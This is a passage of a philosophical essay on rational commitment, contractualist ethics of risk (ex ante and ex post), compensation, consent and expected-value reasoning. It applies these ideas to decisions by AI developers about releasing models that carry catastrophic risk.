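In Parfit's main example, two people live on a desert island and can read each other's intentions. One, the bomber, regularly threatens to set off a bomb to enslave the other, the castaway. The castaway can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, because a bomber who can see this has no reason to threaten. The castaway succeeds, but then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless the castaway hands over a coconut.

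Gauthier once held that an act is rational whenever it comes from a disposition that the agent reasonably expected to benefit from when adopting it. On this view, the castaway should refuse to hand over the coconut, even though refusing means death. Gauthier later required that the agent still have reason to think that adopting the disposition made their life go better. The castaway no longer has reason to think so, and may therefore hand over the coconut.

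Parfit then changes the story so that the castaway would have died some time ago without the disposition to ignore threats. Adopting it made the castaway's life go better, since even dying today means having lived longer. So Gauthier's revised test still implies that the castaway should die over a coconut. To rule out the thought that death might be better than slavery, Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed, so the castaway will soon be free. He responds "So what?" to the appeal to past benefits in a note on Gauthier's deterrence paper.

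The exclusion of apocalyptic threats doesn't seem to cover this case. It applies where a failure would do more harm than the whole policy has done good, but this disposition has already given the castaway extra years of life, which no failure can undo.

Gauthier could avoid this problem by requiring that the disposition benefit the person who has it *now*. The castaway could then rationally give in, because ignoring threats has become disastrous. But this requirement would ruin Gauthier's defense of keeping promises. Being trustworthy benefits the farmer while the farmer is trying to get help. Once the neighbor has helped, the farmer would be better off losing the disposition for just long enough to break the promise.

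The table shows how the three tests apply to the farmer and the castaway. The promise counts as a separate disposition, and the assumption is that an agent whose disposition fails the test should do whatever is best from then on.

| Test of the disposition | Lucky farmer | Unlucky farmer | Castaway | Castaway whose life it once saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reasonably expected it to pay when adopting it | Help | Help | Refuse and die | Refuse and die |
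| The agent still has reason to think that adopting it paid | Help | Don't help | Give in | Refuse and die |
| Having it pays now | Don't help | Don't help | Give in | Give in |

None of these rows gives the result Gauthier wanted. The only test that always lets the castaway live also lets the lucky farmer cheat, so it fails to support the cooperation he was trying to explain.

Parfit thinks it can be rational to adopt a disposition and irrational to act on it. His example, which he credits to the economist Thomas Schelling, is a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so the robber can see that threats are useless and has less reason to kill anyone. Taking the drug is rational. But while its effects last, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants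 to preserve them. These acts come from a useful disposition, but if the robber already knows what the drug does, they achieve nothing, and it is very hard to believe that they are rational.

According to Gauthier's principle, as Parfit understands it, an act is rational if the disposition behind it is useful. The principle therefore applies both to the farmer who helps as promised and to the drugged man who acts madly. One could object that these cases are very different, because only the farmer can explain why the promise was worth making. But the principle doesn't require such an explanation, so someone who wants to defend keeping promises without also defending madness would need a narrower principle.

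Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, had already made a similar reply about nuclear deterrence. Gauthier argued that anyone who accepts a policy of deterrence can't consistently reject the acts it requires. Lewis saw no inconsistency, because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are two different acts, and one can be right and the other wrong. Parfit adds that a deterrent policy needs only the intention to retaliate in order to work, and that any later retaliation is an unwelcome side effect.

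Parfit and Gauthier can both advise the farmer to become someone who will keep the promise, if there is no easier way to get the neighbor's help. A farmer who succeeds and is then unlucky will help the neighbor. On Gauthier's earlier view, helping is rational. On Parfit's, it is an irrational act that follows from a rational choice to acquire the disposition. The difference matters in practice when the farmer reconsiders before setting out, because a farmer who agrees with Parfit will look for a way to lose the disposition.

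Such a farmer might not be able to make a sincere promise. Gauthier thinks that people can't sincerely intend to do what they believe they will have no good reason to do. Parfit replies that they sometimes can, though they may need drugs or hypnosis. Kroon (1996) goes further in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, arguing that a fully rational person can sincerely intend to retaliate while knowing that retaliation would be irrational. If Kroon is right, people can have the benefits of a commitment without accepting Gauthier's account of when it is rational to carry it out.

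MacIntosh suggests changing what one wants instead. Before promising, the farmer should come to care more about keeping promises of this kind than about the harvest. Helping in the unlucky case would then best satisfy the farmer's new desires, so the farmer would have no reason to break the promise. Many people do seem to care about their promises in this way. But it is strange to change one's desires on purpose, and a farmer who could do so at will before the promise might be able to change them back afterward. MacIntosh replies that the farmer would no longer want to change them back.

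### Resolute choice and updateless decision theory

Other theorists think it is rational to carry out the original plan. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen defended *resolute choice*. A resolute person adopts the plan with the best prospects and carries it out because they adopted it, even if they would choose differently when looking only at what can still happen. McClennen contrasted this with *sophisticated choice*, in which a person predicts their later choices and rules out any plan they would abandon. A resolute farmer promises and expects 6.4, whereas a sophisticated farmer harvests alone and gets 5.

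McClennen argues on practical grounds that people who can be resolute can expect to do better, because they don't have to give up good plans or pay for devices that force them to follow through. Most decision theorists reply that a choice should depend only on what it can still affect, and the unlucky farmer can't do anything about the 80% chance that didn't come up. The practical argument depends on when we compare people. Before the luck is known, the resolute farmer's expected payoff is higher by 1.4. Among farmers who have had the neighbor's help and then bad luck, the resolute ones end up with 0 and the others with 10.

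*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009 on the online forum LessWrong, goes further. An agent who follows it asks which policy has the highest expected value as judged before they learned anything, rather than which act is best given what they have learned. They then do what that policy requires in their situation, even if they never made a promise or thought about the matter beforehand.

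The standard example is the *counterfactual mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov described on the same forum in 2009. A stranger who is extremely good at predicting people tells you that they have tossed a fair coin. If it had landed heads, they would have given you $10,000 only if they had predicted that you would hand over $100 on tails. It landed tails, so they ask for the $100. You know that the stranger is telling the truth and will never return.

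Judged before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so an updateless agent pays. Paying is the better policy even if the predictions are imperfect, as long as the stranger predicts payers and refusers equally well and is right more than 50.5% of the time.

Gauthier's later test doesn't support paying for a single offer. If you never committed to paying, you have no commitment to honor, and if you did, paying leaves you $100 worse off than if you hadn't. Over 100 such offers, though, a policy of paying would earn about $495,000, and on his account you would have a reason to pay each time the coin landed tails. An updateless agent treats a single offer the same way as one of a hundred.

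Many people find it absurd to pay once the coin has landed tails, because the $10,000 is out of reach and the $100 buys nothing. Supporters can correctly answer that people who are willing to pay do better on average. But the same kind of argument did not persuade Parfit, who thought that a way of thinking could be useful without being correct.

A more technical objection is that it is unclear what point the agent should judge from. In the puzzle, that point is just before the toss of a fair coin, but real people never had a moment when they knew nothing and had a probability for everything. If you go back far enough, you also have to consider strangers who might have offered $10,000 to people who *refuse* to pay. If such strangers seemed just as likely beforehand, a policy of paying would have no advantage. An updateless agent's choices therefore depend on probabilities that nobody ever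 assigned, and there is no agreed way to choose them.

The theory also lacks the kind of limit that Gauthier came to accept. An updateless castaway refuses to hand over the coconut if ignoring all threats was the best policy from the start, and an updateless agent carries out an apocalyptic threat if making it was part of the best policy. Supporters can say that such disasters will be rare when the policy is well chosen. That doesn't help someone facing one, but supporters would say that a policy shouldn't be judged from that person's position.

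### From rationality to morality

Gauthier says that his essay is about rationality, not morality. When he discusses a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay, he remarks that readers will find this patently immoral, and sets the point aside. His test compares how the agent's own life goes with and without the commitment. Other people's welfare counts only if the agent cares about them. The farmer in the story doesn't, so his neighbor's loss doesn't count.

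Morally, the neighbor's loss matters most. The neighbor insisted that the promise cover bad luck, because otherwise it wasn't worth accepting. The neighbor then gave up a sure 9 in reliance on it, and will get 0 if the farmer breaks it. The farmer's bad luck is a poor reason to make the neighbor bear the loss. It might excuse breaking the promise if keeping it would ruin the farmer and breaking it would harm the neighbor only a little, but that judgment requires comparing their losses, a step Gauthier's test doesn't include. The test would likewise release a company from a safety pledge that had become too expensive for it, however much the pledge was worth to the people it protected.

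Keeping a promise usually benefits the person who received it, but carrying out a failed threat may harm people who had nothing to do with it. Kavka (1987), in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, considers a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would punish the leaders responsible and stop them from dominating the postwar world. But it would also kill many millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race, so Kavka takes it to be wrong. He argues that it can still be right to form the intention, because an intention can have effects, such as deterring an attack, whether or not anyone acts on it. He adds that a person who is both rational and morally good couldn't form it.

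The distinction between judging the adoption of a policy and judging the acts that it later requires therefore carries over to morality. According to Lewis, the moral and rational questions coincide when an agent's aims are morally good and so urgent that it would be wrong to pursue them badly. Whatever serves those aims is then also what the agent morally ought to do, so a mistake about whether to stick to a plan is a moral mistake too. This does not apply to a farmer who wants only a comfortable retirement or to a company that cares only about its profits.

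## Can a risk be justified to the people it ends up harming?

Suppose the careful developer's release kills a million people. The developer can tell the bereaved families that releasing the model had better prospects than any alternative. They might fairly ask, "Better for whom?", since the people who died got little out of it. This question is most central to *contractualism*, the moral theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. Under this theory, whoever imposes a risk must be able to justify it to each person who bears it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out the best-known version in 1998, and contractualists still disagree about how the theory applies to risk.

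### Complaints about harms and complaints about chances

Suikkanen (2019) explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that Scanlon's theory relies mainly on two rules. First, people may object to a principle only because of what it would do to them personally. Such an objection is called a *complaint*. Second, it is unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. Roughly, then, the right principle is the one that leaves the worst-affected person with the weakest complaint.

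On Scanlon's view, we may not add different people's complaints together. In his example, Jones is suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If we could add up the viewers' annoyance, with enough viewers it would outweigh Jones's pain. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones however many people are watching, because no single viewer loses anything comparable.

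The rules are easy to apply when everyone knows how a principle will affect each person, but that is rare. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, quotes Barbara Fried's remark that even someone who fires a gun at your head isn't certain to hurt you, since the gun could misfire or be empty. Contractualists therefore have to decide what complaint a person has about a chance of harm.

Under *ex ante contractualism*, the strength of a person's complaint against a principle depends on their prospects under it, so a one-in-a-million chance of death gives them only a weak complaint. Under *ex post contractualism*, it depends on the outcome for whoever ends up being harmed. If somebody is sure to die, that person's complaint has the full weight of a death, even though nobody yet knows who it will be.

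In *Contractualism and risk imposition*, Lenman (2008) thinks contractualism is in some ways well placed to explain why people can reasonably accept a risk of harms that would be unacceptable if imposed directly. The ex ante version explains this most simply, because a small risk of death is a much smaller burden than death.

### Three vaccines

Johann Frick's vaccination cases, published in 2015, show how far the two versions can differ. In these cases, a virus will kill a million children unless they all receive the same vaccine, chosen from three.

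| Vaccine | Result | Strongest complaint ex ante | Strongest complaint ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one leg paralyzed | A paralyzed leg | A paralyzed leg |
| 2 | Each child separately has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | A 0.1% chance of death | Death |
| 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy, and 1,000 die because of a known genetic trait | Certain death | Death |

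The ex ante version ranks vaccine 2 first, vaccine 1 second and vaccine 3 last. The ex post version ranks vaccine 1 first and probably treats the other two as equally bad. With vaccine 2, about 1,000 children will die, and each of them loses far more than the use of a leg. The probability that it saves everyone is less than 1 in 10^400.

Frick defends vaccine 2 by considering one child at a time. Rüger illustrates the argument with a child called Ann, whose life is worth 10 to her if she is healthy, 8 with a paralyzed leg and 0 if she dies. Vaccine 1 gives her 8 for certain. Vaccine 2 has an expected value of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose it, and the same is true of every other child. If Ann dies, the people who chose vaccine 2 can say that they did what was best for her, given what they knew, whereas people who chose vaccine 3 couldn't say that to the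 1,000 children it was never going to help.

Frick also considers a case in which a girl called Clara is the only patient, takes vaccine 2 and dies. He thinks she would have had no complaint about the choice, and that it would be odd if she gained one because 999,999 other children took the same risk. Defenders of the ex post version, among whom Suikkanen counts Sune Holm, can reply that the cases differ because a death is certain only when there are many children. They can also say that Clara has a complaint even as the only patient, at least if somebody else made the choice for her.

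Scanlon originally held the ex post view but later moved to the ex ante one, crediting an early version of Frick's article. On the ex ante view, an AI developer could justify a release to everyone whose expected benefit from it outweighs the risk to them. It would need a different justification for people who bear the risk and get nothing from the release.

### Does it matter whether we know who the victims are?

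Rüger objects to the ex ante version by changing vaccine 3 slightly. Doctors have tested all the children and know that the vaccine will fail for exactly 1,000 of them, but a computer failure has destroyed the list of names. As far as anyone can tell, each child now has a 0.1% chance of dying. Frick's view therefore permits this vaccine but forbids the original vaccine 3, although the same number of children will die and the only difference is that the names were lost.

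In another of Rüger's cases, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. You must choose whether he shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25, whose heavy glass will stop the bullets but shatter and disfigure the hostages. Disfigurement lowers the value of a life from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, both versions require you to spare her.

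If the boxes are opaque, the ex ante version instead requires you to let the villain kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Shooting that box gives each hostage an expected value of 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62, while shooting the heavy boxes gives each about 9.52. With fewer than 20 hostages in the heavy boxes, the answer would be different, so the number of people on each side matters after all. Rüger thinks contractualists set out to avoid just this kind of trade-off, in which one person dies to spare many others a much smaller harm.

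Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, tries to repair the ex ante version by separating two kinds of complaint. Some belong to a person whose identity is fixed before anyone acts, such as "the hostage behind the ordinary glass". We may not know who that is, but the description refers to the same person whatever we do. Others belong to "whoever turns out to die", who could be different people depending on chance. Steuwer gives full weight to the first kind and bases the second on each individual's chance of harm. This protects the hostage and the children on the lost list, while still allowing vaccine 2 if its failures are truly random.

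The same distinction could matter for AI. Suppose a model might help someone make a pathogen that kills only people with a rare gene, and nobody can find out who has the gene. On Frick's view, everyone has the same small complaint. On Steuwer's, the people with the gene have a much stronger complaint than everyone else, because only they are in danger.

Steuwer's repair depends on real chance in the world, as well as ignorance about it. Rüger doubts such chances exist. If they don't, the victims of vaccine 2 were also fixed from the start, and Steuwer's view would seem to forbid vaccine 2 along with vaccine 3.

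Scanlon at first rejected the ex ante version for a different reason. A rule that chose a few people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects, because each person would be far more likely to benefit from the research than to be a subject. Frick replies that every stage of a policy must be justifiable to each person when it is carried out, and nobody could justify strapping down an unwilling subject. Under this test, unlike under resolute choice, good odds at the start don't settle what to do later. A developer that learned after a release that its model was dangerous could not defend leaving it in service by citing the good odds at release.

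### Does the ex post version forbid ordinary life?

Elizabeth Ashford's example of air travel is a standard objection to the ex post version. Pieces occasionally fall off aircraft, and with enough flights one is bound to injure somebody on the ground. That person loses more than any passenger would lose by traveling another way, so the ex post version seems to forbid flying. Similar reasoning would rule out much driving and building. Fried (2012) argues more generally in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that principles which really avoid adding up harms would rule out all action if people applied them to everyday risks.

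Suikkanen cites Holm's reply that banning activities such as aviation would also have victims, because these activities save lives and prevent other serious harms. The reply works well for ambulances that ignore traffic rules. If speeding ambulances kill one person and save two, there are complaints about death on both sides, and many contractualists would then choose the option that saves more people. The reply works less well for vacation flights. An AI developer could use the same defense for a model that speeds up the search for new drugs, but not for one that mainly writes advertisements.

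Suikkanen's own solution is to count both risks and realized harms. If someone plays Russian roulette on you and the gun doesn't fire, you can still complain about the risk. If it does fire, you can also complain about being shot. A child who receives vaccine 1 can therefore object both to the paralyzed leg and to having faced certain paralysis, while a child killed by vaccine 2 can object to dying and to having faced a 0.1% risk of death. Suikkanen argues that if risks count for enough, the complaint against vaccine 1 is stronger, and the ex post version permits vaccine 2 after all.

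On Rüger's scale, paralysis is a harm of 2 and death a harm of 10. If we measure a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability and give it the same weight as a realized harm, the complaint against vaccine 1 is 2 + 2 = 4 and the complaint against vaccine 2 is 10 + 0.01 = 10.01. The complaint against vaccine 2 is weaker only if risks have slightly more than four times the weight of realized harms. But then someone who survived one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, would have a complaint about two-thirds as strong as a complaint about death. Suikkanen allows that the survivor's complaint may be much weaker.

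Suikkanen could measure risks differently, and points out that some version of the theory will match almost any set of verdicts about such cases. That protects the theory from counterexamples, but it also means we have to know which risks are acceptable before we can choose the weights.

Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, defends a stricter position, the ex post version of contractualism. It forbids an activity only when somebody is almost certain to suffer serious harm, and even then compensation can often make the activity permissible. Where compensation can't, Endörfer is willing to accept that perhaps planes shouldn't fly over the homes of people who get nothing from air travel.

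### When everyone shares one fate

Most of these examples involve separate risks to many people, but an AI catastrophe might kill everyone or no one. Steuwer compares three ways of spreading the same risk, two of which come from Michael Otsuka. The table uses a million people, each with a one-in-a-million chance of death, whereas Steuwer's cases involve forty million Californians.

| How the risk is spread | Chance that anyone dies | Expected deaths | Chance of death for each named person | Chance of death for "whoever is worst off" |
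|---|---|---|---|---|
| A giant roulette wheel picks one victim | 100% | 1 | 1 in a million | 100% |
| Each person faces a separate gun that fires at random | About 63% | 1 | 1 in a million | About 63% |
| One gas cloud kills everyone or no one | 1 in a million | 1 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

Each person has a 0.999999 chance of surviving, so the chance that all one million survive is 0.999999 to the power of a million, or about 37%. That leaves the 63% chance that at least one person dies. The expected number of deaths is still one, despite the 37% chance of none, because there is also a 26% chance that at least two people die.

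The ex ante version treats all three rows alike. If the ex post version discounts complaints by their improbability, there is a strong complaint against the wheel, a weaker one against the guns and almost none against the gas. With the gas, everyone shares the same fate, so the worst-off person's risk is no greater than any named person's. The two versions therefore agree exactly about the gas, and both may permit it for the sake of a fairly small benefit to someone.

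Steuwer regards this as a problem for ex post contractualists, who often accuse their rivals of neglecting victims nobody can identify. To treat equal numbers of expected deaths equally in the gas case, as they would like to, they would have to add up a million tiny complaints. If they allow that, it is hard to see why they can't also add up the football fans' complaints.

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, applies the point to AI. Arthur, a philanthropist, can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research that will reduce a country's risk of a fatal catastrophe from one in a million to one in two million. The country has 100 million people, so the research saves 50 lives in expectation. If those people faced separate risks, the ex post version could favor the research, because Arthur could expect about 50 fewer people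 to die. But they share one risk, and the research improves each person's chance of survival by only one in two million. Both versions therefore favor the ten patients.

Curran argues that allowing complaints to be added up only when they are similar in strength doesn't help. We would expect a passerby to run a tiny risk of being hit by a car to save a choking child, which suggests that a complaint about a tiny risk of death is too weak to be weighed against one about near-certain death. Curran finds it hard to give up either the ban on adding up small complaints or the belief that we may work to prevent catastrophes, and suggests that perhaps no moral theory can consistently include both.

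A developer could use the same reasoning in reverse. Both versions would seem to favor a release that was certain to save ten patients but had a one-in-two-million chance of killing 100 million people, even though the release would cause 50 deaths in expectation.

But the two versions sometimes give different verdicts on AI, and when they give the same verdict, it isn't always lenient. The next table gives the risk from one release by each developer if a catastrophe kills a random million of the world's eight billion people, and if it kills everyone.

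| Developer and catastrophe | Chance of death for each named person | Chance that somebody dies |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, a million die | 1 in 80 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Careless, a million die | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Careful, everyone dies | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Careless, everyone dies | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

If a million people would die, the ex ante version might permit even the careless developer's release, because many people would accept a 1 in 800,000 chance of death for a useful product. Under the ex post version, the relevant risk is the 1 in 100 chance that somebody dies, which supports a far stronger complaint. If everyone would die, the two versions agree again, but this time both forbid the careless developer's release, because hardly anyone would accept a 1% chance of death for a better chatbot.

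Contractualists also judge principles that cover many cases, so a developer can't ask people to consider each release separately. A principle that allowed 100 releases, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction, would expose everyone to a total risk of about 1%.

Neither version of contractualism treats a 1% risk to all of humanity as worse than a 1% risk to one person, because neither allows different people's complaints to be added together. Frick accepts that contractualism can't be the whole of morality. In one of his cases, a mining company can either rescue a trapped miner or spend the money on safety work that would cut the risk of death for each of the other miners from 3% to 1%. If there are a million other miners, the safety work would save 20,000 lives, and Frick agrees that considerations from outside contractualism then favor it. Rüger finds this ad hoc and notes that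 ex post contractualists could also appeal to such considerations. Both versions seem to need them to deal with extinction risks.

The two versions agree only if ex post contractualists discount complaints about harms that may never happen. Endörfer explains that ex post contractualists don't limit complaints to actual victims, because they are trying to guide decisions before anyone knows the outcome. Counting only actual victims' complaints would mean that nobody has a complaint if the gas stays harmless and a million people have full complaints if it doesn't. It would also share objectivism's drawback that a careless developer who harmed nobody could not be faulted.

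### What the unlucky are owed

Actual victims seem to have a special claim to compensation, even if nobody wronged them. Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to falling aircraft debris. Ten million people live under flight paths as he does, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of such an injury, and $500,000 would fully compensate for the injury. The airlines could pay that amount to each person who is injured, or they could pay 50 cents to everyone at risk and nothing more to those who are injured.

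The expected payment is 50 cents per person under both schemes, so a risk-neutral person has no reason to prefer the first. If the airlines raise the advance payment to a dollar, such a person should prefer the second. Endörfer concludes that the ex ante version can't explain why Jeb should get more than a dollar for his arm, and calls this callous. The ex post version can, because the money reduces the burden on the person who actually loses.

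Ex ante contractualists could reply that everyone has a duty to help people in need. Endörfer answers with a dilemma. If that duty only requires taking Jeb to the hospital, he is still much worse off than he could have been. If it requires making up for his whole loss, ex post contractualists can rely on it too, and their view no longer forbids air travel.

Another reply is that most people dislike risk and would rather be insured. Endörfer suggests that a larger advance payment, such as $10,000, would change their minds. But paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, while compensating ten injured people would cost about $5 million. Whoever had to pay might reasonably object. Still, many people would probably give up insurance against a one-in-a-million risk for a few dollars, which is enough for Endörfer's argument.

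Compensation can't justify every risk. Nobody may load five chambers of a six-chambered gun and fire it at strangers' legs, however generously they pay afterward. Compensation may also cost so much that the people who have to pay it could reasonably reject the activity. Endörfer counts death as a harm that nobody can compensate. A developer could pay bereaved families for their own losses, but that wouldn't compensate the people who died.

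A promise to compensate victims or their families does nothing to justify a risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. The developer could only pay people in advance. If each life were worth $10 million, a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction would call for $1,000 per person, or $8 trillion in total. The careless developer, whose risk is 100 times higher, would owe $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. Even then, people who can't refuse the payment haven't agreed to take the risk at that price.

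### Consent

A surgeon who proposes a dangerous operation needs the patient's informed consent, and Häggström asks whether AI companies need something similar from the public, since it seems wrong at first for a chief executive to risk other people's lives without asking them. He takes up a problem with this requirement raised by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Giving everyone a veto over projects that affect them would let one person stop almost any large project, and the technological progress that has made societies rich would halt. Without a veto, people can't opt out, and Hansson thinks it is then misleading to speak of informed consent.

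Contractualism offers a kind of limited veto. Anyone can reject a principle, but only if their complaint is stronger than the complaints other people would have about the alternatives. This avoids Hansson's problem, but it doesn't require asking anyone. Steuwer stresses that contractualists care about whether an act *could* be justified to people, including people who never raise the complaints they have. A developer could therefore decide in private that nobody could reasonably object to its plans, even though it had a large financial interest in the answer.

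Häggström argues for collective consent through democratic elections. He expects advanced AI to disrupt every part of the labor market and transform society even if it causes no catastrophe, so he thinks that going ahead without a clear democratic mandate is an injustice to everyone. A real mandate would require election campaigns centered on AI risk and voters who understood the subject, and Häggström wrote in August 2025 that neither existed.

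An election would at least take the decision away from the companies that profit from it. But a majority that expected to benefit could still impose the risk on a minority that didn't, and contractualists would ask how the majority could justify this to the minority. A catastrophe might also harm people outside the country that voted. If American voters approved a release that could kill people everywhere, a farmer in Kenya would have had no more say than if the company had decided alone.

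## Does a good expected value justify a gamble that can be lost only once?

Contractualists ask how a risk looks to each person who bears it, but people who defend a risky policy more often point to its average result. A policy that sometimes goes badly can do more good over many uses than a cautious one, just as a bank can lose money on one loan and still profit from its lending overall. This defense is weaker for AI catastrophes, because a bad enough one would leave nobody to make the later bets that could offset the loss.

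### The argument from the long run

In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao imagines ten hikers trapped by an avalanche. One rescue plan has a 50% chance of saving all ten and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The other will certainly save four. The gamble has the higher expected value, five lives against four, but many people would choose the safe plan, and Zhao sees nothing obviously wrong with that if we look at the choice on its own.

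He thinks nearly everyone would switch to the gamble if they were choosing a policy for many such rescues. Over 100 rescues, the gamble saves 500 people on average and the safe plan saves 400. The gamble has only a 2.8% chance of saving no more people than the safe plan. Luck matters less over many rescues because the gamble's expected lead grows in proportion to their number, while the typical deviation from that lead grows only with the square root of their number. With 100 times as many rescues, the lead is 100 times as large but the typical deviation only ten times.

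The decisions don't have to be similar. Everyone makes many choices under uncertainty, and Zhao argues that anyone who isn't extraordinarily averse to risk would want to choose the option with the higher expected value every time. An extraordinarily risk-averse person, in his sense, would for example rather lose $5 for certain than take a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10.

A rescuer could agree with all this and still want to play safe today. Zhao first answers that the rescuer should apply resolute choice to all the decisions of a lifetime. He admits that this doesn't work for people near the end of their lives, who have too few decisions left for their luck to even out. His second answer is that if every rescuer plays safe, they will almost certainly save fewer people in total, which none of them wants, and no rescuer has a special claim to be the exception.

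### Where the averaging fails

Zhao's argument applies only if luck in each decision is independent of luck in the others and no single decision has far higher stakes than the rest. He also sets aside choices that actively impose risks on people. That alone makes his rescuers, who didn't cause the avalanche, a poor model for AI developers.

If one coin toss settled all 100 rescues, the gamble would save either 1,000 people or nobody, and repeating the rescue would offer no protection. *Expected Utility Maximization*, an introductory article, gives the example of a medicine that has a 1% chance of always working and a 99% chance of never working, so treating more patients doesn't bring the results closer to the average. The outcomes of AI releases may be linked in a similar way. If every company uses the same technique to keep its models under control, and the technique fails above some level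 of ability, it could fail for all of them at about the same time.

The condition about stakes is just as hard to meet. In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson replies to Zhao that however many small gambles a moderately risk-averse person expects to face, some gamble is large enough that they should still choose the safer option. His examples of rare, momentous decisions include Harry Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons against Japan. Zhao concedes that such exceptions exist but thinks they are few, and Wilkinson answers that these are the cases where having the right theory matters most.

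A risk-averse person can also need a very large number of repetitions before preferring a gamble with the higher expected value. Wilkinson compares a charity that will certainly cure one person of blindness with one that has a 1 in 100 chance of curing 101 people. Suppose someone values cures by their square root, so that four cures are only twice as good as one. That person would have to face the same choice more than 2,500 times before preferring the gamble, which is far more than the number of major releases any AI company has made.

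*Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* adds the condition that the decisions people face later must not depend on how they chose earlier. Extinction violates this condition. At the careless developer's risk of 1 in 100 per release, a thousand releases would cause ten catastrophes on average. If each killed a million people, all ten could happen, and we could weigh ten million deaths against the benefits of the other releases. But a catastrophe that killed everyone could happen only once, and every release planned for later would bring no benefit.

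### The Kelly rule

Gamblers call this problem ruin. *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* illustrates it with a coin-tossing game in which heads pays back three times your stake and tails takes the stake. If you bet everything you have on each toss, your expected wealth grows by half every time, since 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If you start with £100, your expected wealth after ten tosses is £5,767. But that average comes entirely from the 1 in 1,024 chance of tossing ten heads in a row, which would leave you with about £5.9 million, while a single tails would leave you with nothing.

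The *Kelly rule* is a formula for choosing what share of your money to stake on a repeated bet. If you stake a share *f*, heads multiplies your wealth by 1 + 2*f* and tails multiplies it by 1 − *f*. About half of a long run of tosses will be heads, so the rule is to stake the share that maximizes (1 + 2*f*)(1 − *f*), the combined effect of one head and one tail. In this game that share is a quarter, which gives 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125.

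| Share staked on each toss | Expected wealth after ten tosses | Wealth after five heads and five tails | Chance of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | £325 | £180 | 0% |
| A half | £931 | £100 | 0% |
| Everything | £5,767 | £0 | 99.9% |

*Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* argues that maximizing expected value works as well for repeated bets as for single ones. If that is right, humanity's reason for never staking everything on one technology cannot be that expected value fails when bets are repeated. When someone bets on ten independent coin tosses, maximizing expected wealth on each toss also maximizes expected wealth at the end. Someone who cared only about expected money should therefore bet everything every time the odds are favourable and accept near-certain bankruptcy. That may seem crazy because hardly anyone values their five-millionth pound as much as their first.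 The Kelly rule suits people who value money by its logarithm, so that each doubling is equally good and losing everything is infinitely bad. They should follow it even if they will bet only once.

AI development involves the same choice about values. Suppose each release carries a 2% chance of extinction, which we count as zero value, but makes the world 3% better if humanity survives. Each release then multiplies the expected value of the future by 0.98 × 1.03, or about 1.009. After 100 releases, the expected value is about two and a half times what it was at the start, but there is an 87% chance that humanity is extinct.

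Switching to logarithms would prevent this, but it would also make extinction infinitely bad, so no benefit could justify any chance of it, however small. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, just as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. A rule against every such risk would forbid everyday activities, which is absurd. Extinction therefore has to count as a very large but finite loss, and the Kelly rule doesn't determine how large.

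### A gamble taken only once

Some philosophers think expected value should not be defended by appeal to the long run. Someone asked Papineau (2008) why the average payout of a dice game should matter to a person who will play only once. The game costs $2 and pays $6 on a six, so the average payout is $1. Papineau replied that what happens in the long run is irrelevant to whether the bet is rational. If he is right, problems with long-run arguments don't count against expected value, but its defenders need another argument for it.

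Tomasik (2014) argues in *Why Maximize Expected Value?* that, in some situations, the option that helps the most individuals on average also gives each individual the best chance of being helped. This is true of the avalanche if nobody can tell which four hikers the safe plan would save. The gamble gives each hiker a 50% chance of survival, while the safe plan gives each only 40%. Every hiker then has reason to prefer the gamble, even if there is never another avalanche.

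But this reasoning could also support releasing an AI system with a 1% chance of killing everyone, if the system had a 99% chance of preventing a disease that would otherwise kill 2% of humanity. Releasing it would make each person safer and cut expected deaths from 160 million to 80 million. Many people would still oppose the release, because humanity would recover from the disease but not from extinction.

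An expected value calculation can include that difference by counting future generations. Häggström cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10^16 people could still live on Earth. A 1% chance of losing them amounts to 100 trillion expected lives, more than a million times the 80 million saved. Häggström considers this an impractical detour, since the threat to people alive today is reason enough to act. But whether my imaginary release is justified depends almost entirely on whether those future people count. Expected value may be the right standard for a single choice, but it gives good guidance only if we value the outcomes correctly.

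### One disaster or many separate deaths

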